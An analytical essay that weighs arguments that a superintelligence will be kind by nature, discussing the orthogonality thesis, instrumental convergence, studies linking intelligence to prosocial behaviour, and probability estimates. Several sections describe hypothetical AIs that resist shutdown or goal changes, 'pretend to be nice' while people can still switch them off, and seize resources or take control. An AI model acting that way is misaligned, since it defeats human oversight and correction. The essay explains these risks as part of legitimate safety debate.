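# Arguments that superintelligence will be kind by nature: why they recur and how to answer them

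## What the arguments claim and how to test them

A benign-by-nature argument is an argument that a superintelligence will treat people well because of its intelligence or its origin, without deliberate work to make it do so. A superintelligence is an artificial mind that far outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. Nobody has built one, so every such argument is a forecast. The forecast matters in practice because, if kindness comes with intelligence, much of the effort to give AI systems good goals is unnecessary.

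Several people have made these arguments recently. The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, wrote that any AI powerful enough to threaten our survival would also be "intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence". In October 2025 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, granted that a brilliant mind could in theory have a stupid value system, but argued that in practice "certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of value systems". Mo Gawdat, former chief business officer of Google's research arm, Google X, said on a podcast that things will improve only when AI replaces "the evil people at the top" (Fortune, 2025). The essayist Oliver Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asked why a superintelligence would bother to exterminate anyone when it could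 leave Earth, bargain with us, or treasure the biosphere as an irreplaceable library.

These four disagree about a good deal. Franzen worries that people will use AI to kill one another. Gawdat expects years of dystopia before the machines take over and rescue us. Goertzel wants developers to raise their systems with care. Kornetzke shares the general alarm about the pace of research, but his argument does not depend on a superintelligence loving anyone. Yet all four infer how a system will treat people mainly from how capable it is. Gawdat said this most bluntly in an interview, Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, where he called superior intelligence altruistic "by definition".

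### Intelligence and goals

The definition of superintelligence given above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which counts "general wisdom" and social skills among the fields in which such a mind would outdo us. Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either, because they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect.

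Bostrom did not conclude that a superintelligence would be kind, even though the definition includes wisdom. He thought it could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its original motivations would be up to its designers. On this view, working out what is good is separate from wanting it. Philosophers dispute whether the first leads to the second.

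*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defined intelligence more narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man might still plan very well, and anyone dealing with him needs to know what he will do.

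The narrow meaning of "intelligent" also prevents someone from making "intelligent beings are good" true by definition, by counting only beings with decent values as intelligent. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, replies that a system able to surround a star with solar collectors is just as powerful if we don't call it intelligent.

An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake. Its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help it reach something else. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some instrumental goals help with so many different final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His example is filing a tax return. Few people love doing it, but most do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly everything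 they care about.

An AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay would not value its survival for its own sake, but it would have a reason to stay switched on, because it can't count sand when it is off. It would also have a reason to protect its goal, because it can predict that a version of itself devoted to human welfare would count less sand. Arbital illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he can foresee that he would commit murders after taking it, and he currently thinks murder is bad.

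Bostrom allowed that an agent might sometimes rewrite its own goals. It might do so to let others verify that it will keep a bargain, because it wanted from the start to become a compassionate sort of agent, or because some part of a goal takes more resources to store than that part is worth. He also noticed that humans are happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. The reason to protect goals is therefore strongest for an agent that has settled goals and understands them clearly, and weaker for one that is still finding out what it wants.

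Gathering resources has a similar logic, and one line of mathematics is enough to show it. Let A be the set of plans an agent can carry out today, and let B be the set it could carry out with more energy, material and computing power, so that B contains everything in A and more besides. Then for any way U of scoring outcomes,

max U over B ≥ max U over A.

The best plan in the larger set is at least as good as the best plan in the smaller one, whatever U measures, whether progress in curing malaria or grains of sand counted. Freedom from interference also enlarges the set, because the agent cannot complete a plan that people would halt halfway.

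The inequality leaves out the difficulty of getting the resources, and it shows only that having more is "at least as good" as having less. An agent with a small job that it can finish this afternoon may have no use for more resources. Kornetzke's remarks about space concern this difficulty, since Earth has more than eight billion people who would resist, while nearly everything else within reach is uninhabited.

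None of this involves malice, and it need not involve open conflict. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips can have instrumental reasons to do scientific research, or to "pretend to be nice (for now)", as Arbital puts it. Friendly behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about a system's final goals when people can still switch it off than when they pose no threat to it.

### Three claims under one name

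Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal", so a mind of enormous ability could hold on to a goal as silly as counting sand. He pictured intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with every point standing for a possible agent.

The orthogonality thesis allows for exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Arbital states that the thesis is about the whole space of possible designs. For every achievable goal, there is at least one possible agent that pursues it intelligently, but this does not mean that every kind of machine can take on every goal.

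People use the name for three quite different claims, and slide between them.

The thesis proper is that a clever agent with bad goals is possible, and the case for it is strong. In Arbital's example, aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and we would eat, do research and keep the factories running along the way. A machine could do the same reasoning because it wanted the paperclips themselves. The weak form of the thesis is only that such a machine exists somewhere among the possible designs. The strong form is that the machine would need no twist or defect to keep it pursuing paperclips, so its task would be exactly as hard as making them. To refute the strong form, a critic would have to show that wanting paperclips makes an agent worse at getting them than being paid for them would.

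Bostrom also drew support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, never move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis does not depend on Hume's view. Even if certain beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them. An extremely intelligent mind might also never form those beliefs, or might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. So the thesis can be true even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being who grasped them, as long as a system can be very good at planning without being fully rational in that sense.

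A separate claim is that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so that learning how intelligent an AI is should not change anyone's estimate of what it wants. In symbols, P(kind | highly intelligent) = P(kind). This does not follow from the claim that every combination of intelligence and goals exists among the possible designs, because some combinations could still be much more common than others. A library can own a book in every written language and still hold mostly English ones. The two claims are easy to confuse because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and because intelligence and goals are pictured as axes along which agents can freely vary.

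A correlation is defined only over a population, and the set of all possible minds has no given frequencies for different kinds of mind. Goertzel conceded that a mind drawn at random from that set would almost certainly not care about humans, but replied that nobody will draw one at random. He said people will build their "mind children" from a very biased distribution, starting with some version of human values. Supporting the claim that goals are independent of ability would require evidence about how goals vary with ability among minds that exist or that people are likely to build. Goertzel thinks such evidence points the other way, citing as an example that mammals are emotionally warmer than reptiles.

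Independence between intelligence and goals would not be bad in itself, either. If developers managed to give every system good goals, regardless of its intelligence, then intelligence would carry no information about goals and everyone would be safe.

The claim that real AI systems will probably have bad goals is a forecast about engineering and the people who do it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is a strong version. The research scientists at MIRI, an institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made a similar forecast in November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion moderated by Dwarkesh Patel (2026). Kokotajlo said that people will probably lose control to AIs with the wrong goals within a couple of years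 unless the AI companies slow down substantially. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who debated him, disagreed mainly about how soon AI research might speed itself up.

Patel said another crux between the two men was how much we can infer about future AIs from the fact that present ones mostly seem pretty nice. That is the right kind of question for the forecast. The answer depends on three things that the orthogonality thesis doesn't address: how reliably training produces the goals developers intend, whether those goals hold as systems gain power, and how much time developers leave themselves to check.

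The possibility of a clever agent with bad goals does not by itself show that anyone is in danger. A car without brakes is also possible, but whether the next car will lack them depends on how the factory builds cars. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is logically possible, and that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a human-respecting goal would be easy in practice. According to Arbital, the thesis allows that people could build a nice AI, but also that they could try and fail, in which case the AI would not automatically decide to be nice.

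The thesis rules out a guarantee that superintelligence will be kind. It therefore contradicts Gawdat's "by definition", and also Franzen's claim if he means it without exceptions. Goertzel's claim is compatible with the thesis because he speaks only of what is likely, and a claim about a tendency has to be judged on its merits.

### The four premises

A tendency needs something to produce it. Between "it is far more intelligent than we are" and "it will treat us well" lie four steps, and an argument that leaves one out has a gap:

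- *Insight*: intelligence brings some understanding or taste, such as a grasp of moral truth or an appreciation of how interesting people are.
- *Motivation*: this changes the system's final goals.
- *People*: living humans faring well is what serves those goals.
- *Priority*: the goals last, and they outweigh rival goals.

Franzen's sentence contains all four. First, his AI has to see something of worth in humanity, which is the insight. Second, it has to want that thing, not merely notice that humans value themselves. Third, it has to want people to be alive and doing well. "Continued existence" falls short of that, since ten thousand humans in a reserve would continue to exist. Finally, the AI has to put this wish first when another of its projects needs the land.

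Some premises are easier to accept than others. Many people who fear superintelligence accept the insight premise, and Bostrom came close to it when he said that such a mind could surpass us in moral thinking. The motivation premise is more contested, partly because an agent with settled goals has an instrumental reason to protect them, even from its own reflections. The people premise often goes unnoticed because "it will value life" and "it will value knowledge" both sound friendly, though neither refers to the people now living.

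Kornetzke compares a possible bargain between humans and machines with the trade in nutrients between plants and fungi, in which neither partner cares about the other. If a superintelligence cooperates on those terms, its final goals need not change, so the argument does not need the motivation premise. It then relies more on the other two premises. People must be worth more to the superintelligence flourishing than dead or confined, and this must remain true as it grows stronger. An argument from origin holds that AI has picked up kindness from human writing. It relies on training where the other arguments rely on reflection, but it still has to show that the system learned kindness as a goal of its own and not just knowledge of how kind people talk.

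### Putting numbers on an argument

Because all four steps must hold together, modest doubts about each of them add up. Suppose someone gives insight a probability of 0.9. If insight holds, they give motivation 0.5. If both hold, they give the people premise 0.5, and if all three hold, they give priority 0.7. These figures are invented for the sake of the arithmetic. The chance that the whole chain holds is then

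0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.1575,

or about 0.16. A person who thinks every single step is at least an even bet has ended up with less than one chance in six.

The numbers after the first are conditional probabilities. The one about people, for example, is the probability that human flourishing would serve an AI's goals, given that insight has already reshaped those goals. Someone who forgets the condition may picture an arbitrary AI and answer 0.2, which wrongly lowers the product to about 0.06.

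The result measures the support that one argument gives to its conclusion. It is not the probability that a superintelligence will be kind, because a superintelligence might be kind for some other reason. Write q for the chance of kindness if this particular chain breaks somewhere. Then

P(kind) = 0.1575 + 0.8425 × q,

on the assumption that an unbroken chain guarantees kindness. If developers are good at instilling decent goals and q is 0.6, the total comes to about 0.66. If q is only 0.1, the total is about 0.24. The same weak argument sits comfortably inside an optimistic view and a pessimistic one, and anybody who announces a 16% chance of a good outcome on the strength of it has made a mistake.

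Having several such arguments raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but by less than if they were independent, because they tend to share premises. Six independent arguments, each with a 0.1575 chance of succeeding, would give a chance of about 0.64 that at least one does. Suppose instead that a single fact, whether understanding ever reshapes a machine's final goals, settles the motivation premise for all six, and that its probability is 0.5. The chance that at least one succeeds then falls to about 0.45, and adding more arguments of the same type could never raise it above 0.5.

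A more basic objection to multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is that any claim looks improbable if someone splits it into enough of them. Ten steps at 0.9 each come to about 0.35. The same happens with predictions of disaster. A prediction split into four steps at 0.8 each gets about 0.41, and the same prediction split into eight steps at 0.8 gets about 0.17, although nothing about the world has changed. If the extra steps really do subdivide the old ones, their conditional probabilities should be higher to compensate, but people who estimate them one at a time often fail to raise them. Including a step that the conclusion doesn't need also makes the product too low.

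So the product deserves only modest trust. Using the same four premises for every argument at least stops critics from adding steps to the arguments they dislike. It also helps to estimate the conclusion's probability directly and recheck both figures if they are far apart. I would put more weight on finding the weakest premise than on calculating the product precisely, since that is where evidence could change someone's mind.

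### Kind by nature or kind by design

The term q in the formula above includes the case where people set out to make a superintelligence kind and succeed. That hope differs from the benign-by-nature arguments, though optimists often express the two together. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* proposes very capable systems that always work in the service of people and tend to keep to particular domains, rather than having unlimited scope and a high degree of autonomy. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats safe motivation as a technical problem and describes how he thinks people might solve it. Neither proposal would make much sense if intelligence automatically produced good motives.

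One way to tell the two hopes apart is to ask whether the AI would still treat people well if its developers had made no effort to make it kind, or had aimed at something else. It is kind by nature if it would, and kind by design if its kindness depends on their having tried and succeeded.

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom similarly distinguished three ways of predicting what a superintelligence will want. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it. If it is a copy of a human mind, it may inherit human motives, though he warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. And even if we know nothing about its final goals, we can predict some of its instrumental ones. Kindness by design relies on the first method. The argument that AI will be kind because it learned from us loosely resembles the second, with human writing in place of a human brain, and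 the argument that it will find us useful applies the third.

Goertzel's position mixes the two hopes. His remark about what minds "naturally develop" is a claim about nature. But he also wants architectures that emphasise compassion and self-reflection, control of AI spread among many parties, and early work in education, healthcare and science to shape the system's values. He says that even all this would guarantee nothing. Most of his optimism seems to rest on that programme. Showing that intelligence does not bring compassion by itself answers the claim about nature, but the programme must still be judged on whether it would work.

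## Does greater intelligence bring goodness?

According to the argument from wisdom, wise people are good, and a superintelligence would be the wisest mind ever, so it would be good. Alan D. Thompson, who advises organisations on AI and once chaired Mensa's international committee for gifted families, gives a version of this argument in *Solace* (2025). He thinks that people who predict disaster imagine an intelligence "divorced from wisdom", which "splits what nature joins together". The idea comes easily enough that Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies on whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence.

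"Wisdom" has a fuller and a thinner meaning. In the fuller sense, a wise person has good aims as well as good judgement, so a brilliant poisoner isn't wise. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research going back to 1941, uses the word in roughly this sense when it treats wisdom as putting morality into action. In the thinner sense, wisdom is sound judgement based on wide understanding, such as knowing how people will react or which plans will backfire, and a shrewd tyrant can have plenty of it.

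The argument that a superintelligence would be wise, and that wise minds have good aims, depends on what "wise" means. If wisdom includes having good aims, wise minds have good aims by definition. But then we can't assume that a mind that outperforms us at nearly everything is wise, because whether its aims would be good is the point in dispute. If wisdom is only good judgement, a superintelligence is wise almost by definition, since Bostrom counted general wisdom among its abilities. The argument then relies on the factual claim that minds with better judgement tend to have better aims, which might be false.

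### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Moral competence is the ability to understand, predict and explain moral judgements. Moral motivation is caring about acting well, such as by avoiding harm and being fair. A good nurse needs both. A con artist who targets lonely widows also needs a lot of moral competence, because he has to know what a kind and trustworthy man would say.

The test case is the clever psychopath, who can predict what others will find cruel but doesn't mind being cruel. If high intelligence prevented this, psychopathic traits should become clearly rarer as intelligence rises. The research group Clearer Thinking found two meta-analyses on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and in both the correlations with cognitive ability were practically zero. In the group's own sample of 701 people, those with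 higher IQs scored somewhat lower on narcissism (r = −0.20) and sadism (r = −0.24), but about the same on Machiavellianism (r = −0.02).

Some philosophers reply that psychopaths don't really understand morality and merely repeat what others say about it. They may be right, but the argument still fails. If real understanding requires caring, a superintelligence could be superb at predicting and explaining moral judgements without really understanding morality. The gap is then in the insight premise instead of the motivation premise.

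Professors of ethics are a more favourable test case for the claim, since thinking about right and wrong is their job. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity and keeping in touch with one's mother. It compared some of the answers with direct evidence of behaviour. Ethicists had stricter views on some of these matters, notably meat and charity, but they did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight. Ethicists are probably no more intelligent than their colleagues, so the result is only weak evidence about intelligence, but it counts against the idea that more moral reflection reliably produces better conduct.

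### Intelligence and conduct in people

The best evidence for a link between intelligence and goodness comes from Sweden, where nearly all men born between 1951 and 1979 took an intelligence test when they enlisted for military service at 18 or 19. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) matched the scores of 1.2 million people with later records of charitable gifts, voting and car ownership. *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026) reports that men who scored one standard deviation higher (about 15 IQ points) were 40% more likely to have given to charity, 31% more likely to have voted and 14% more likely to own an eco-friendly car. These percentages are relative: turnout in the election studied was 45.5%, so 31% more means roughly 14 percentage points.

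Clever men might simply have had parents who taught them to give and vote, so the two economists compared 5,786 pairs of twin brothers. The brother with the higher score was still more likely to give and to vote, but the association was only about half as strong, and the difference in car ownership was no longer statistically significant. In a working paper of the same title, Elinder and Erixson (2023) had put the differences between twins at 26% for giving and 11% for voting. They identified twins by parents and quarter of birth, so the pairs include fraternal twins, who differ in their genes as well as their scores. Cleverer people also don't seem to be more prosocial simply because they earn more, a finding that surprised Erixson, he said in Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025).

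This is respectable evidence that intelligence, or something close to it, makes Swedish men more likely to do certain public-spirited things. But the bar for those things was low, since one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) in four years counted as giving to charity. Elinder and Erixson deny that giving, voting or buying such a car is "solely, or even mainly" prosocial. And people with lower scores may help in ways that no register records, such as looking after a neighbour.

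Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, gave 518 Chinese undergraduates a test of abstract reasoning and questionnaires about how often they helped others in everyday life, how much empathy they felt and how much being a moral person mattered to them. Students with higher test scores reported more helping. The correlation was statistically significant, but in a sample of that size even a correlation of about 0.09 would be, and the students were describing their own behaviour. The headline of Tyshko's (2020) report on the study, *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds*, left out the more interesting result, which was that empathy and moral identity could account for the link. The cleverer students may have helped more because they also cared more.

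Studies of values give mixed results. Anglim and Marty (2024), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, analysed data from 15,552 Australian adults who took intelligence tests and a values questionnaire as part of a job application. People with higher general intelligence put more weight on benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and self-direction, and less on security, tradition and conformity. Hedrih (2024) points out in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* that all the associations were weak. The one with benevolence came entirely from crystallized intelligence (knowledge and skill acquired through learning), while fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) had no link with benevolence. In Sweden, by contrast, fluid intelligence was the strongest predictor of good deeds. The Australian result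 may also partly reflect how applicants presented themselves, since they had a reason to look benevolent and the well-read ones may have known better how to do so.

Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, found that people with higher general intelligence endorsed all six "moral foundations" on a questionnaire less strongly. These foundations are kinds of concern that people treat as morally important: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The standardised coefficient was −0.19 for care and equality together and −0.24 for the other four. A second, preregistered study gave −0.18 and −0.25. According to Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, the first study had 463 people with complete data and the second had 857, all in the UK.

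This is weak evidence that intelligence corrupts, since a coefficient of −0.19 corresponds to less than 4% of the variation between people. Zakharin and Bates also measured what people say matters to them, while Elinder and Erixson measured what people did, and someone who is unmoved by moral language can still donate to a famine appeal. Other studies find almost no relationship. Clearer Thinking reports a negligible positive correlation between IQ and empathy, and Kretzschmar et al. (2022) found in four samples that morally valued traits were independent of fluid intelligence, apart from love of learning.

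Among humans, intelligence seems to be linked to some kinds of moral behaviour, but the link is modest and can be positive or negative depending on the measure. The pattern is not consistent enough to support predictions about a new kind of mind.

### Cooperation when the other side can answer back

Experiments on repeated games give a clearer result. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) compared groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar, as they played games in which cooperation could benefit the players. Intelligence had a large positive effect on cooperation in the long run. The effect was strong where players had to weigh a gain now against a loss later.

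A small calculation shows why foresight helps. Suppose two players each get 3 points a round while both cooperate. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 5 points in that round, but the partner never cooperates again, and from then on both get 1. Let d be the chance that there is another round. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − d) on average, and cheating now is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation pays at least as well when

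3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d,

which means when d is at least 0.5. A clever player is more likely to see this and to resist the quick gain.

If one player is strong enough to take 4 points a round by force after the partner stops cooperating, the condition for that player becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + 4d. Then d must be at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. A player with enough foresight to cooperate before will now cheat. Intelligence made the players better at finding the profitable course, and cooperation was profitable because each could punish the other for cheating.

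Two further findings fit this reading. The evidence is mixed from laboratory games about generosity, such as the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Elinder and Erixson list four studies in which cleverer people gave less, three in which they gave more and two that found no association. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game like the one above, fell when players learned each other's intelligence scores. Cleverer players put less trust in less able partners. In a game where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, cleverer players tried to force the outcome they liked best when the stakes were not very unequal. These were small differences between human beings, so it would be rash to scale them up to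 a superintelligence, although any human it dealt with would be the less able partner.

### Why the human pattern may stop with humans

Economists and psychologists have offered several explanations for the link in people, most of which depend on how humans live. Clever people may see more clearly that favours get returned. They can also more easily earn back what they give away, and generosity may signal this to potential friends and partners. These reasons apply only to an agent that lives among others whose help and good opinion it needs. Another explanation is that clever people better understand what others need, but con artists can use the same understanding to exploit people. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested that ethical reasoning is a side effect of an intelligence that evolved for other purposes. This could apply to any mind, provided that moral reasoning can motivate one that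 starts with no sympathy for anyone.

As a crude model, suppose that the good someone does on purpose equals how much they care multiplied by their skill. If care is 1, doubling skill doubles the good. If care is 0, skill makes no difference, and if care is −1, more skill means more harm. A researcher who surveyed a population where nearly everyone cares at least a little would find that more skilled people tend to do more good, but would learn nothing about what happens when care is zero.

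The evidence suggests that something similar happens in people. The cleverer students in China helped more because they had more empathy and a stronger moral identity. In the University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life*, Chris Dawson reports that among more than 24,000 people in the UK, those with higher cognitive ability trusted others more, but the effect was about half as large for people who grew up with disadvantage. The relationship was also weaker in poorer countries. Dawson's explanation is that clever people in safe surroundings learn that trusting others benefits them, while people in harsher places have less chance to learn this.

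*Intelligence and Moral Development* describes the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's theory that babies inherit a "starter kit" for moral learning: an unusually sociable temperament, attention drawn to faces and voices, and powerful general machinery for learning and memory. Children then develop their moral thinking through years of dealing with other people, and the result can be faulty or incomplete. On this account, the general learning machinery is the ingredient that most resembles intelligence, and a machine could have far more of it than humans do while lacking the other two.

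The Swedish scale also doesn't distinguish among men with IQs above about 126, where its top category began. If each standard deviation added 14 percentage points to turnout, a man four standard deviations above the average would have a 102% probability of voting. The relationship therefore can't stay linear, and we can't tell from the data what happens at higher levels of intelligence, even for humans.

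The correlation might still hold in machines, because developers might give their systems something like human social feelings, or the systems might pick them up from human writing. But the kindness would then depend on those feelings, and intelligence would only make it more effective.

### From gifted children to language models

In *Solace*, Thompson openly extrapolates from humans to machines, beginning with a century of research on gifted children. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman studied more than 1,500 of them and found that the average nine-year-old in the group scored like a fourteen-year-old on tests of trustworthiness and moral stability. Leta Hollingworth found children with exceptionally high IQs to be unusually compassionate and truthful. Miraca Gross gave such children the Defining Issues Test, a measure of which considerations people think matter most in a moral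 dilemma, and they scored extraordinarily high for their age.

Microsoft researchers later gave the same test to language models, and Thompson compares the two sets of results. GPT-4 scored 55.68, ahead of two of Gross's children, Jonathon with 50 and Fred with 48. University students averaged 44.1, and the older model GPT-3 scored 29.84. The researchers also tried new dilemmas that could not have been in the models' training data. In one, a schoolteacher in India will be accepted by his strictly vegetarian neighbours only if he hides that he eats meat. Thompson concludes that moral ability grows with scale and that "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be".

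The scores support the insight premise, since GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at picking out the considerations that a principled person would cite. But that is moral competence, and the con artist could score well too. Thompson also cites a comparison in which an AI model gave 9.8 times as many "empathetic" answers to patients as human doctors did. This is also evidence of competence, in this case the ability to write what a caring doctor would write.

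Thompson's own figures also undermine the parallel. He estimates GPT-3's IQ at 115, the same as the average university student's, yet GPT-3 scored 14 points lower on the moral test, which he notes is no better than chance. If two kinds of mind with equal IQs can differ that much even in moral reasoning, then IQ is a poor guide to morals across different kinds of mind.

Thompson addresses the best-known counterexample, Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had an IQ of 167. Thompson blames trauma: at nine months old, Kaczynski spent a week isolated in hospital and came home unresponsive. He argues that AI doesn't suffer as humans do, so no such trauma should spoil its innate kindness. But this explanation takes away much of the support for his claim that intelligence brings goodness. If a week in hospital can turn a brilliant child into a murderer, then intelligence was not enough to make him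 good. A mind that can't be hurt also lacks the ordinary source of sympathy for people who can.

The studies of children also have weaknesses. *Intelligence and Moral Development* criticises much of the older research for how it selected participants and assessed their intelligence. Teachers and parents may well be more likely to put forward considerate children as gifted. Thompson is right that there is no precedent for an amoral superintelligence, but there is no precedent for a superintelligence of any kind.

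### Can bad goals survive good understanding?

A better version of the argument is based on how understanding changes a mind, rather than on the claim that clever people are nice. Part of it is plainly true. People have done enormous harm through ignorance, as when doctors bled patients they wanted to cure. A superintelligence that wanted us to be well would make far fewer mistakes of that sort. In the crude model above, its skill would multiply its care. But an agent that doesn't care about us would use its knowledge to prevent only the accidents that interfere with its own goals. Similarly, a factory owner who learns that his waste is poisoning the river can no longer plead ignorance, but he may keep polluting it anyway.

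Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working on safety at OpenAI, argues in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. He credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He accepts that a superintelligence could master all of moral philosophy and never question its goal of making paperclips, but he denies that this would happen easily. He thinks intelligence and goals are not fully independent, so instead of the orthogonality thesis he accepts at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

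Aaronson's examples are of humans, who already had some sympathy that education could widen, and whose victims could argue, organise and fight back. He also calls the Second World War a giant test of orthogonality, because the more moral side attracted the better scientists. If anything, this shows that decency attracts talent, not that talent produces it. Many of those scientists were Jewish and had every reason to oppose Hitler, however intelligent they were. Aaronson does not claim to be certain. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and wanted research to go ahead "with extreme caution".

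Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* offers reasons that don't depend on human history. Taylor thinks that goals shift with intelligence but don't fully converge. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and diagonality, her name for the opposite view that all minds converge on the same final goals as they grow more intelligent.

One of her arguments starts from consistency. If an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes, a trader can keep selling it swaps until it runs out of money. More intelligent agents will tend to fix such preferences, so their values change as they get smarter. But consistency doesn't push values in any particular direction, because wanting nothing except paperclips is perfectly consistent.

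Another argument is that a mind may have to reinterpret its goals when its concepts change. A person who wants to save souls, and then comes to believe that there are none, has to decide what his goal means in the world as he now understands it. Taylor thinks that every mind faces this problem as its picture of reality improves, and that nobody has found a satisfactory general way to translate old goals into new concepts. Even "paperclip" is a rough, human-scale concept that may fit badly into a superintelligence's physics.

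She also doubts that minds divide neatly into beliefs, which change with learning, and values, which don't. An ideal agent chooses the action a that maximises the sum of P(w) × U(a, w), where w is a way the world might be, P is how likely the agent thinks it is, and U is how good the agent finds the result. If we double P for some of those worlds and halve U for the same ones, every product stays the same. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again doesn't alter the choice. The original and altered agents have different beliefs and values but act identically, so behaviour alone can't settle which part is the goal. Taylor considers this weaker than the argument from consistency.

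Her most hopeful observation on this question is that people who think hard about values tend to notice symmetries. For example, they become less willing to treat two identical beings differently just because they are made of different atoms. A superintelligence might go much further and become impartial in some sense. But being impartial between minds would not make it loyal to humans, and it might prefer a billion efficient digital minds to the people whose farmland would be taken for the computers running them.

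Obliqueness supports the motivation premise by explaining how understanding could change what a mind wants. It doesn't support the people premise, and it makes the priority premise harder to defend, since good goals could drift just as bad ones could. Taylor guesses, "very intuitively and roughly", that values lie only 3 degrees from the diagonal, so she is far more convinced than Aaronson that intelligence shapes goals. Yet she says that superintelligences need not be morally good. The researcher Wei Dai commented that aligning AI is as important as ever as long as mature superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values match ours.

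An essay posted in April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, draws on the philosopher Nick Land and goes further than Taylor. It accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist but predicts that it would lose to rivals that value intelligence and capability for their own sake. Unlike these rivals, the maximiser has to keep working out how to use what it knows about the universe to make paperclips, and it has to resist every change to itself that would make it more adaptable but lead to fewer paperclips. The essay concludes that if many systems compete and modify themselves for long enough, the winners will be those whose final goal is something like more intelligence.

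The obvious reply is that a paperclip maximiser can also pursue intelligence as an instrumental goal, then make its paperclips after it has won. The essay concedes that this is possible but doubts that the original goal would survive so much reflection. It sees the central question as whether a system with a stupid goal could get far enough ahead to shut down all competition, leaving no rival to exploit that weakness. One commenter added that ants do very well without being clever, and that easy copying might favour swarms of simple, fast-changing agents over highly intelligent ones.

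Even if the essay is right about selection, its argument gives humans no assurance of good treatment. Its author says so repeatedly, and adds in the comments that peaceful coexistence is not a likely outcome. A machine whose final goal is more intelligence has uses for our land and energy, just as the paperclip maximiser does. Selection would also work against kindness, because caring for humans takes resources that rivals could put into growth. If selection removes a pointless love of paperclips, we have no reason to expect it to preserve a love of people. In an invented example, one group of machines grows by 11% a year, while another uses a little of its resources for human welfare and grows by 10%. If they start equal, the first is about 2.5 times as large after a century and more than 8,000 times as large after a thousand years. People or machines could prevent this outcome by agreeing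 to limit competition.

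## Would it discover and obey moral truth?

Besides competition, a mind's goals might change because it finds out that they are wrong. This possibility is the basis for the philosophically strongest argument that superintelligence will be kind by nature, because the argument doesn't extrapolate from how clever people happen to behave.

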